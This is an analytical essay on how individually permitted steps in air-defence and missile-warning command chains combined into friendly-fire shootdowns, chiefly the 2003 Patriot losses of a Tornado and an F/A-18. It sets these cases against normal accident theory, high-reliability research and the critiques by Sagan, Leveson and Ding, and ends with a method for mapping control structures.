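# How Reasonable Thresholds, Override Rules and Assumptions Combine into Unsafe Escalation in Human-Machine Command Systems

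## Layered command systems and the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armed forces that watch for missiles and hostile aircraft divide the work between machines and people. A radar detects an object, and a computer classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or unknown. A crew considers the classification along with whatever else it knows, then fires, holds fire or passes a warning up to a headquarters, where people with more authority but usually less detailed information make the same kind of judgment. A missile may leave only a minute or so for the whole process, and deciding that quickly makes it harder to be right. These systems usually work, but occasionally a crew destroys a friendly aircraft even though it followed its orders and most of the equipment worked as designed.

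A *layer* is one stage of the chain, human or machine, that receives information, makes a decision and passes on the result. It raises an alarm or acts at a *threshold*, which may be a level of evidence, a time or a distance. Lowering the threshold brings more *false alarms* (harmless events treated as threats), while raising it brings more *misses* (real threats not treated as threats). Some layers have an *override*, the power to stop, delay, reverse or replace another layer's decision. Every system has a *default*, which is what it does if nobody intervenes or answers.

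*Assumptions* are what a layer's designers or crew take to be true about the world, or about another layer, without checking. For example, a missile crew makes an assumption when it relies on headquarters to know where friendly aircraft are.

Together, these can form an *escalation path*, a sequence of permitted steps that leads from an ambiguous signal to a harmful or hard-to-reverse action. Because the rules permit every step, an inspector who checks each layer against its own rules may well pass them all. An *interaction accident* is one that can be explained only by how the parts affected one another, not by any single fault or error.

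During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Together, the two cases contain all of these elements.

### The Patriot chain

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a truck-mounted cabin, the engagement control station, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. An officer called the tactical director oversees several batteries from the battalion's command post, the Information and Coordination Central. In 2003 a coalition air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of air defence as a whole.

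Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which nothing fires until an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traced the history of automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The mode's control logic came from Safeguard, an earlier American system designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among many ambiguous objects, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. But engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and intricate for a person to approve step by step, so crews used automatic mode for them from the 1991 Gulf War onwards.

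The problem with the default appeared almost immediately. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Patriot units in the Gulf began reacting to false targets on 18 January 1991, two days before the first real missile attack on that theatre. Soldiers in those units had no part in the decision to fire. The units later switched to a manual mode, which returned the decision to the operators.

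### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The most detailed public account of the British loss is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile struck the aircraft at 17,938 feet at 02:48 local time, just after the pilot had begun the descent, killing him and the navigator instantly.

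The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted in its review of Patriot's performance that the system had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Batteries could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The Tornado could therefore become a target only if the computer classified it as a missile. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by flight profile and certain other characteristics, and these criteria were very broad because programmers had written them to cover the many types available worldwide. As the Tornado started down towards its airfield, its profile met the criteria, and the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading directly at them.

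Broad criteria have some justification, because a battery that misses an anti-radiation missile loses its radar and perhaps its crew, and a designer who can't know where the Army will next send the system has reason to cover every type on the market. For this war, however, the Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, in line with what Iraq was known to have.

The next check was identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. IFF has several modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado did not answer. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the Board found no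 firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew its IFF had failed.

According to the Board, Patriot identified hostile missiles partly by their lack of an IFF reply. The missing reply therefore counted twice, once as a failed attempt to prove the aircraft friendly and once as evidence that it was a missile.

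The crew also had few people outside the battery to consult, because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links, and they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Board suspected that the missing equipment had also made it hard to obtain the Mode 1 codes, so the same delay may have weakened two safeguards.

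The rules of engagement, which state when force may be used and on whose authority, allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats and included little on how to recognise a false alarm. The battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command's own inquiry found no negligence and judged that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

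Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British Board listed eight groups of contributory factors, and its wording about them varies in strength:

| Condition | What the Board concluded |
|---|---|
| No Mode 4 reply from the Tornado | A reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement |
| Crew fired within about a minute | Had they delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed |
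| Battery lacked the wider air picture | A better picture would likely have helped the crew identify the aircraft as friendly |
| Mode 1 codes not loaded | The gap increased the probability of the accident |
| Return procedures took no account of Patriot positions | The aircraft might otherwise have flown a different route |

Only the finding on the Mode 4 reply is categorical. That makes it tempting to call the transponder the cause and stop there. But the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly throughout, in many training exercises as well as in the war, so unanswered queries must have been fairly common, and hardly any of them ended in a shootdown. (The finding on Mode 1 is weaker than it may look. If the power supply to the whole transponder had gone, the right codes in the battery would have made no difference.)

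In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre described the accident as the failure of three separate and independent safeguards: automated identification, IFF and the human operator. He judged that any one or two of these failures would have been manageable, but not all three together. That conclusion seems right, but "independent" overstates how separate the safeguards were. The computer used the missing IFF reply as an input when classifying the aircraft, and the operator had little information beyond the resulting symbol and the same missing reply. To illustrate with invented figures, if three independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, all three fail together once in a million. If the transponder still fails once in a hundred times, but each failure gives the computer an even chance of misclassifying the aircraft and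 the crew approves half of the resulting engagements, all three fail together once in 400 times (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5).

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a safeguard. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. A battery could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement. This made holding fire the practical default, as intended.

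It also gave the word "ready" two meanings. A person would understand bringing a launcher to ready as preparation, but when the battery was in automatic mode with a hostile track on its screen, doing so removed the last thing preventing a launch.

On the night of 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Riggs, a television reporter who had been travelling with the Patriot battalion involved, heard intelligence officers predict heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area (*Blue On Blue*, 2004). What followed is known mainly from Central Command's summary, on which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) is based. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command post designated it as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and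 concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the unit under its protection. With each report the operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he wanted only to prepare. Either he did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, or he forgot in the moment what that implied. The first available launcher engaged. Riggs's unnamed sources added that the crew could have pressed a single tab to see whether the object was moving at missile or aircraft speed, but that the interceptors had launched before anyone could look. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s, was killed.

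Accounts disagree about the order. The Washington Post wrote that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the engagement deliberate. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quoted the investigators directly as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". That is much closer to Hawley's version, which is probably right, and to what Riggs heard from his sources. NBC News also reported a violation of procedures. If that is correct, the F/A-18 shootdown is a less clear example than the Tornado shootdown of escalation through permitted steps alone.

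It is less clear what the operators were looking at. According to Central Command's summary, they mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley holds that radar interference produced a false track with no object behind it, and that the interceptor, when it arrived, switched on its own seeker to find a ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18 because it was nearby. Scharre considered that lock-on possible but unexplained. In MIT Technology Review, the physicist Theodore Postol proposed that batteries close together picked up each other's radar signals, computed false targets from them, and matched those targets to real aircraft. The battalion's data recorders were not working that night, according to Riggs, so the question may never be settled.

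If Postol is even roughly right, the corroboration was weaker than it appeared. Agreement between two batteries and a command post looks like three independent reports, but when interference between neighbouring radars creates the false target, that agreement adds almost no evidence that the target is real. People acted on the assumption that a second battery's report was independent, though the published accounts do not describe this assumption as a rule or a design feature.

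Another battery of the battalion, about 100 miles to the south, faced nearly the same situation that night. Its display reclassified the other F/A-18 from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said it too had orders to launch, but it was further to the rear and had more time, and its officers waited to examine the flight data. They held fire, and the aircraft flew on. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once while it was out of contact with the command post. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer believed the display. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they fit the British Board's opinion that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado.

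### The Defense Science Board's figures

The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004, and only a summary of its report is public. It judged Patriot's missile defence favourably overall. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas under Patriot protection, and Patriot units engaged all nine. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles did any damage. In the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over about 60 Patriot batteries. The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

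How bad the two shootdowns look depends on whether they are compared with engagements or with sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators, counted eleven engagements by US units. Nine were against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of engagements were mistaken. Across 41,000 sorties, the rate is one in 20,500, which sounds fairly safe. Both figures are correct. Suppose the command chain wrongly fires on an average of one friendly flight in 20,500 and never misses a real missile. In a war with nine missiles and nine friendly flights, the expected number of wrong shots is 0.0004. For the same chain in a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it is two. The Board similarly noted that, with possible observations of friendly aircraft running into the millions,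 even a very small failure probability could produce such incidents.

It named three shortfalls:

1. Combat identification. Mode 4 IFF had done badly, and the Board was "puzzled" that a weakness so familiar from exercises had never attracted the resolve for a proper repair.
2. Situational awareness. People tended to assume that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft passed each other data and agreed on which track was which. The links and the ability to match tracks were not there, and a battery could be "very much alone".
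3. The operating philosophy, along with the protocols, displays and software that went with it. Operation was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, and it suited a sky full of friendly aircraft badly.

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot, mistaking the battery for an enemy one, destroyed it with a missile (Ding, *Machine Failing*, 2024). Nobody was hurt. Pilots already dreaded airspace under Patriot cover because the radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often. Both command chains had sensible rules for defending themselves, but the actions of each had become inputs to the other.

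### No single error was enough

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, interference very probably produced a false track near Karbala, and the tactical director misjudged what his order would do. The claim about interaction is only that no single error was enough to cause either shootdown.

Five conditions contributed to the Tornado shootdown: a silent transponder, broad criteria, thin communications, a self-defence rule and only a minute to decide. The aircraft would have landed with a working transponder, and probably would have if the Patriot crew had been less rushed. If the silent transponder had been the only one of these conditions, the aircraft would still have landed, and the fault would have been logged for maintenance. At least one of the conditions was necessary, and none was sufficient. An investigator who asks only whether the accident would have happened without each factor can easily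 mistake the first "no" for the whole explanation.

This kind of accident needs to be kept apart from two neighbours, since the remedies differ.

Unsafe escalation can happen without any fault. Neither shootdown is a clean example, but a hypothetical variation on the Tornado case is. In this version, the aircraft has a working Mode 1 transponder but no Mode 4 equipment, and the battery has sensible orders to accept only Mode 4 replies, since an enemy can imitate unencrypted ones. The aircraft descends without answering the Mode 4 query, its flight profile matches that of a threat, and the crew fires in self-defence. Every component meets its specification and every person obeys the rules.

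The other extreme is an accident caused mainly by one decisive error. In March 2001 a Navy pilot at the Udairi range in Kuwait mistook an observation post for his target and dropped three 500-pound bombs on it, killing five Americans and a New Zealander. DVIDS's *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range* reports that Central Command's investigators named pilot error as the main cause and listed three contributing factors. The error was therefore not the only cause, but a pilot who bombs the wrong spot will do harm under almost any set of rules, and the harm can be explained without interacting layers.

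The Tornado shootdown falls between the two, since it began with a minor fault that the surrounding rules made dangerous. A dead transponder is usually only a nuisance, but the classification criteria counted the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility, and the rules of engagement allowed crews to fire on a target classified as hostile.

The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to classify. If neighbouring radars were merely picking up one another's signals, no component need have been broken, and there was almost no hardware fault. The director did make an error, but if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the launchers would have waited for approval before firing, even with the same words from him. This suggests a rough test, which is to keep the error and vary the arrangements around it. The error was decisive if the harm would still occur under most variations, but if several ordinary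 variations would prevent it, the arrangements are the place to look for the cause.

Ding's study raises a serious objection to explaining the losses as interactions. He grants that the ghost tracks behind the F/A-18 loss look like a novel and unexpected interaction, but argues that most of the other problems were already known. Exercises had exposed the IFF problem. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and the Army neither corrected this nor included it in operator training. Even the ghost tracks had a precedent. According to an internal Army document that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. On this view, the decisive error was the decision, years earlier, to field and keep a system with known defects, and the word "interaction"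 plays that down.

Ding is right about the facts, and Hawley, who had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, called the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". But an accident can be foreseeable even if no single error was enough to cause it. The known defects were present on all 41,000 sorties and did no harm of this kind on nearly all of them. They led to a shootdown only when combined with a particular descent, a dead transponder and a battery without its radios. Ding's evidence does rule out the excuse that interaction accidents are by nature unforeseeable, because several of the contributing problems were in test reports before the war began.

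Sorting an accident into one of these kinds takes evidence that is rarely available at first. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, reported that Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, noted that friendly fire had already brought down three US F-15s early in the war with Iran, and a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. "Incorrect targeting" could describe a pilot's decisive mistake or the last step in a sequence of events that began with a transponder that was not transmitting, and the full investigation of the F-16 is still under way.

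## Judging how prone a system is to interaction accidents

An analyst usually has to judge a command chain before it has had an accident. The first step is to estimate how much of the danger comes from the individual layers and how much from the way they affect one another, because that determines where effort should go. Better transponders and stricter maintenance help against failing parts, but they do much less for a chain whose sound parts can combine badly. Making such a chain safer requires tracing the combinations, slowing the chain down or removing links from it.

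### Perrow's two properties

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Four failures coincided at the plant. According to Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted.

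Perrow defined a *system accident* as one in which two or more failures, perhaps quite small, interact in a way that nobody anticipated in the design, procedures or training. Interaction accidents are a slightly wider category, since they can happen without any failure. Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to system accidents.

The first, *interactive complexity*, is the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or understand at the time. Its signs include parts packed close together, components that serve several functions, feedback loops, controls that influence each other, and instruments that measure only indirectly what the operator needs to know. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a stoppage in the middle has no unexpected effects at the far end.

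The second is *tight coupling*. Steps cannot wait, their order cannot change, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers put in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system people can improvise, as a university does when a lecturer falls ill. Perrow placed whole industries on a chart with these two axes:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
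| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

A failing dam may be impossible to stop, but an engineer can understand what is happening to it. Surprises are common in a university, where people have weeks to deal with them. In the top right cell, a surprising combination can run its course before anyone understands it. Perrow called accidents there "normal" because they follow from the system's characteristics, and he stressed that they may still be very rare.

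Perrow was pessimistic largely because the remedies conflict. Tight coupling calls for central control, since events move fast and only the top of the organisation has the whole picture. Complexity calls for decentralised control, because only the people nearest the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, and they need the freedom to depart from procedure. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to do both. In air defence, an order to engage anything classified as a missile within a minute is right for a real missile, but it removes the pause in which an officer might notice that the "missile" is flying at the speed of an aircraft. Perrow saw no clear way out short of massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency. Where the worst accident would be a catastrophe, he wanted society to redesign the system, shrink it or give it up.

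### An air-defence battery and a missile warning network

The Patriot batteries of 2003 belong in the top right cell. The double-counted IFF reply, the probable interference between radars and the crews' reliance on a screen symbol are signs of complexity, and the one-minute decision is a sign of tight coupling.

The coupling, though, depended on how the crews had set the equipment, and commanders loosened it with a single order to put the launchers on standby. An analyst should therefore plot each operating mode separately on the chart. Perrow might have objected, because according to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, he held that complexity and coupling do not depend on the time of operation. That view is hard to reconcile with a weapon whose coupling changed overnight.

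Perrow put military early warning in the top right cell, and the case for calling it complex is at least as strong as it is for Patriot. Sensors, computers and command posts stand thousands of miles apart, and nobody in the chain sees a missile directly. No such network has ever faced a large nuclear attack, so operators know its behaviour only from exercises, tests and false alarms. Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014), a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons and cited the failed computer chip that produced a false report of a massive Soviet attack in June 1980.

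Coupling is harder to judge. Borning (1987) pointed out that short warning times force the armed forces to rely on computers to analyse data and control communications, which is a sign of tight coupling. But between a warning and a launch, officers compare sensors and confer, and a political leader has to decide. Every known false warning of nuclear attack has ended in that interval. Its length depends partly on policy, since a government that plans to launch before enemy missiles land has minutes, while one whose forces can survive a first strike has much longer. Borrie noted that some governments and experts have long called for "de-alerting", or making the alert and launch systems less responsive. This would move the system down Perrow's chart, toward looser coupling, without changing its complexity.

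The parts of a network can thus be tightly coupled internally but more loosely coupled to each other. Perrow came to a similar view after the year 2000, when the date change made many computers fail but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to each other. In a command chain, the handovers between layers therefore need to be plotted separately on the chart.

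### The high-reliability reply and Sagan's test

Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick took the opposite approach and studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, among them US air traffic control and two Navy aircraft carriers. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) summarised the findings in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Leaders gave safety a high priority, crews trained constantly, and people paid attention to small errors and learned from them. The organisations had redundancy in both equipment and staff. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

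These organisations also practised *deference to expertise*, meaning that in a crisis whoever knows the most makes the decisions, whatever their rank. This answers Perrow's dilemma, because an organisation can run by strict hierarchy on an ordinary day and shift authority to the front line when something strange happens. If that is right, good design and management can prevent the accidents that Perrow considered inevitable.

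The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives to reconstruct accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. His choice of case favoured the more optimistic view, since few organisations have had stronger reasons to avoid an accident, and the nuclear forces also had money, discipline and intensive training.

The two schools made opposite predictions about such an organisation. High-reliability researchers expected redundancy to make it safer, a shared culture to lead front-line staff to respond correctly, and trial and error to improve it. Perrow's school expected backups to add complexity and encourage risk-taking, safety to compete with other goals, and blame and faulty reporting to hinder learning from mistakes.

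Much of what Sagan found fits the second set. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, someone at a radar site loaded a test tape simulating an attack just as a real satellite came into view near Cuba. Neither was dangerous, but together they led the operators to report a missile heading for Florida. Their superiors could be sure of the error only when nothing exploded. Sagan also found that Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders, which intense discipline should have prevented.

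The command system was also slow to act on what it learned. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a nuclear-armed B-52 that strayed to within 300 miles of Soviet airspace in August 1962. The mistake was easy to repeat on that northern route, so a less provocative route was chosen. The orders to change had not gone out when the crisis began, and bombers flew the old route around the clock until it ended.

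Sagan concluded that the pessimists had the stronger case. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, he listed hidden common-mode failures and tight coupling, as Perrow would have, and added his own point that the parochial interests of an organisation's members limit what it learns from accidents. Borrie reports that Sagan also wanted to shift the burden of proof to anyone who predicts that nuclear weapons can be managed safely for ever.

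Yet there has been no accidental nuclear war, and Leveson and colleagues observed that the same near misses can be read as evidence of luck or of robust defences. This record is only weak evidence about the size of the risk. Missile warning networks have existed for about 66 years. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 66 years would be about 52 per cent (0.99 to the power of 66). At 0.01 per cent a year, it would be about 99 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of less than two, although the higher risk is a hundred times as large. Sagan had good reason to look at near misses instead. They show most clearly that the nuclear forces did not behave as high-reliability researchers said a safe organisation should. They are weaker evidence that a catastrophe must follow, because that depends on how many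 barriers remained each time.

### Is the theory testable?

The claim that accidents are "inevitable but rare" is hard to refute, because any constant yearly risk above zero makes an accident almost certain eventually. At 1 per cent a year the chance reaches one half after 69 years, and at 0.01 per cent after roughly 6,900. An accident is inevitable in the strict sense at either rate, but only the higher rate need worry anyone now running a warning centre. Neither a crash nor a decade without one is enough to settle whether Perrow is right.

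If the chart is right, accidents should be more common in the top right cell. Leveson and colleagues found that this matched the record poorly. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners very rarely crash, while mining, which sits fairly low on the chart, has always been dangerous. They also cited refineries and chemical plants as examples of accident-prone manufacturing, which is less fair, since Perrow listed chemical plants separately, next to nuclear ones. A stronger defense of Perrow is that he predicted more system accidents specifically, so a miner killed by a single broken part is not evidence about his prediction.

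To use that reply, however, someone has to measure complexity and coupling without first looking at the accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote in full, that he may have inferred both properties from a rough idea of how often each kind of system failed. They add that he never properly defined coupling, which engineers divide into several kinds, including time, control and data coupling, and that he gave a whole industry one position, although designs within it vary. Experts in different disciplines also still define complex systems differently, as Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) noted in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*.

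The best answer so far is a study by Wolf and Berniker (1999), which measured both properties in the petroleum industry. According to Perrow, the results supported his theory and extended it. But the study covers one industry with many similar plants, and there will never be a comparable sample of missile warning networks. The difficulty of measurement matters less to an analyst comparing two versions of the same chain, who can determine whether a step can wait thirty seconds even if nobody can rate how tightly coupled the whole chain is.

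Many famous disasters also had ordinary causes. Perrow conceded that the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Chernobyl explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. He always held that system accidents are far rarer than accidents from failed components. He blamed the latter on pressure to produce, on investigators with an interest in the verdict, and on companies that leave the public to bear the consequences. His concession is therefore consistent with his theory, but it narrows the range of accidents the theory explains. Maintenance records still matter when judging a system in the top right cell.

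### Leveson's criticism of both schools

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-authors thought that both schools had confused reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but a system made entirely of such parts can still have an accident. In their example, the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, and the movement produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew it would. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. No part had failed, so the loss doesn't fit Perrow's definition of an accident, which starts from a failure.

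They also rejected Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable. On their reading, he treated redundancy as the main way to make a system safer, then showed that it adds complexity. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, and Perrow cited it as a system that had become more loosely coupled over time. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, added that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink. These objections seem right, since Perrow's argument shows at most that accidents are inevitable for a particular design, and only if its owners refuse to change it.

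Their criticism of high-reliability research is harsher and matters more for military command. The high-reliability researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain can postpone flying in bad weather, and described organisations that knew almost everything technical about their own work. Such systems do not belong in the top right cell. Even the best-known example of deference to expertise, that the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, is a special case, because sailors can only call a landing off, and sending an aircraft round again is nearly always safe. A missile crew has no similarly safe option, because holding fire saves a friendly aircraft but can get people killed if the target is a real missile.

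High reliability is also hard to define. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues replied that almost any organisation still in business would pass this test. The Patriot force of 2003 would certainly pass it, with two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties.

One striking success of high-reliability methods is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which exists to keep submarines from flooding. When Leveson and colleagues wrote about it, the programme had gone 45 years without losing a submarine to a hull failure. They attributed this partly to its narrow aim, which rarely conflicts with the mission. Air-defence crews have to stop missiles and protect friendly aircraft, and those aims conflict whenever the screen is ambiguous. Training and an honest reporting culture still help such crews,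 but the evidence doesn't show that these measures are enough.

### Ding's argument about acquisition

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Machine Failing* that both sociological schools begin their analysis too late, because they examine how an armed force runs a system it already has. By then contractors and procurement officials have made most of the important choices. One study of military aviation mishaps that he cites put 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. US military software has traditionally followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers fix the requirements first and then design, build and test in sequence. Operators give feedback near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expected this to produce confusing displays, undiscovered hazards, and well-known hazards that nobody repairs.

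His plainest example of a known hazard comes from the 1991 Gulf War. A Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, because the battery's software lost timing precision when it ran for too long. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they assumed no crew would run the computer that long without restarting it.

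The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 is a better test because the theories offer competing explanations of the same facts. On 3 July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Data from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, yet the crew reported that it was descending. Ding traced the error to the display. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pressed in the 1970s for an indicator of how fast a target's altitude was changing. The display did not have one, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads.

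Another reconstruction looks like a classic system accident. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and matched the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received information about the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. Ding argues that the software should at least have alerted them to the change. That is reasonable, but the error would still have come from an interaction. Ding's argument shows that a designer could have made the combination harmless, as Leveson also argued.

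As a contrasting case, Ding used the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the tool could not handle the number of flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This is thin evidence because it comes from a single mission with a planning tool, and Ding himself doubted that continuous releases would suit nuclear command and control. His other cases are all accidents, and he did not compare them with waterfall projects that never had one, so they show how procurement can build a hazard into a system but not how much it raises the accident rate.

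Perrow's supporters can accept most of this. Ding allows that the way armed forces buy software may be why their systems are so complex and tightly coupled, in which case he has explained the origin of the conditions that Perrow blames for accidents. They disagree mainly about whether anyone saw the danger, since Perrow's system accidents involve combinations that nobody anticipated, while Ding repeatedly finds someone who had anticipated them.

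### Questions to put to a real system

The answers to these questions come from documents, logs and crews, and each school would act on them differently.

1. How long can each step wait, and what happens if nobody answers? If the answer is a few seconds and then a launch, Perrow would want the link loosened or the weapon withdrawn. High-reliability researchers would drill the crew until it could use those seconds well, which has a limit that a stopwatch will reveal.
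2. Which checks depend on the same signal, data link or people? Perrow would count every shared source as complexity. High-reliability researchers might add another check, and Leveson would first ask whether the designers could separate the existing ones.
3. What can the operators see apart from the machine's conclusion? If they have nothing else, deference to expertise has little to work with, however good the crew. Ding would want to know whether any operator saw the display before the contractor had finished it.
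4. Who may depart from procedure, and is there an action that is safe in every case? A front-line power to stop works well where stopping is harmless. If stopping can also kill, Leveson's view is that the person who decides needs information about the whole system.
5. When did the last near miss occur, and on what date did the correction reach the crews? High-reliability researchers would treat a short gap as a sign of health. Sagan would check whether the people who wrote the report had anything to lose by it.
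6. Which defects did testers find before the system entered service, and which of them are still there? Perrow's theory has little to offer on a defect that is already in a test report. Ding would begin with that list, and with the contract terms that decide who has to pay for the repairs.

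## Mapping the chain from sensor to decision: the 1980 missile warning alerts

To answer most of these questions, an analyst needs a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what can command each part of a system and what information comes back. An organisation chart shows who reports to whom but not what anyone can see. For the Patriot battalion near Karbala, it would have shown that the tactical director could give orders to the batteries, but not whether anything in the command post reminded him which mode the batteries were in.

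### Drawing the control structure

The easiest way to map the chain is to start from the harmful action, such as a launch, and work back to the sensors. The map has a box for every layer and for every machine that only reformats or relays messages, which people tend to leave out. Each command is an arrow pointing down and each kind of information is an arrow pointing up, labeled with the equipment it passes through. The labels show which warnings travel through the same computer and therefore deserve less trust than warnings that don't.

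For each box the analyst then writes down:

1. what the layer may command, including whom it can stop;
2. what information it receives, and by what route;
3. what its crew or designers believe about the world and the other layers without checking;
4. how long it has before waiting costs it an option;
5. which actions start automatically at each alert level, and who can call them back.

"Automatically" has to cover actions by people as well as by circuits, because a bomber crew under standing orders to start engines when a klaxon sounds does not decide whether to start them.

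Gaps in the drawing matter as much as the arrows, because a layer that sends a message and gets no feedback cannot check whether it arrived, or arrived as intended. Analysts later use the same drawing to search systematically for unsafe control actions, which are commands that cause danger when given, withheld or mistimed.

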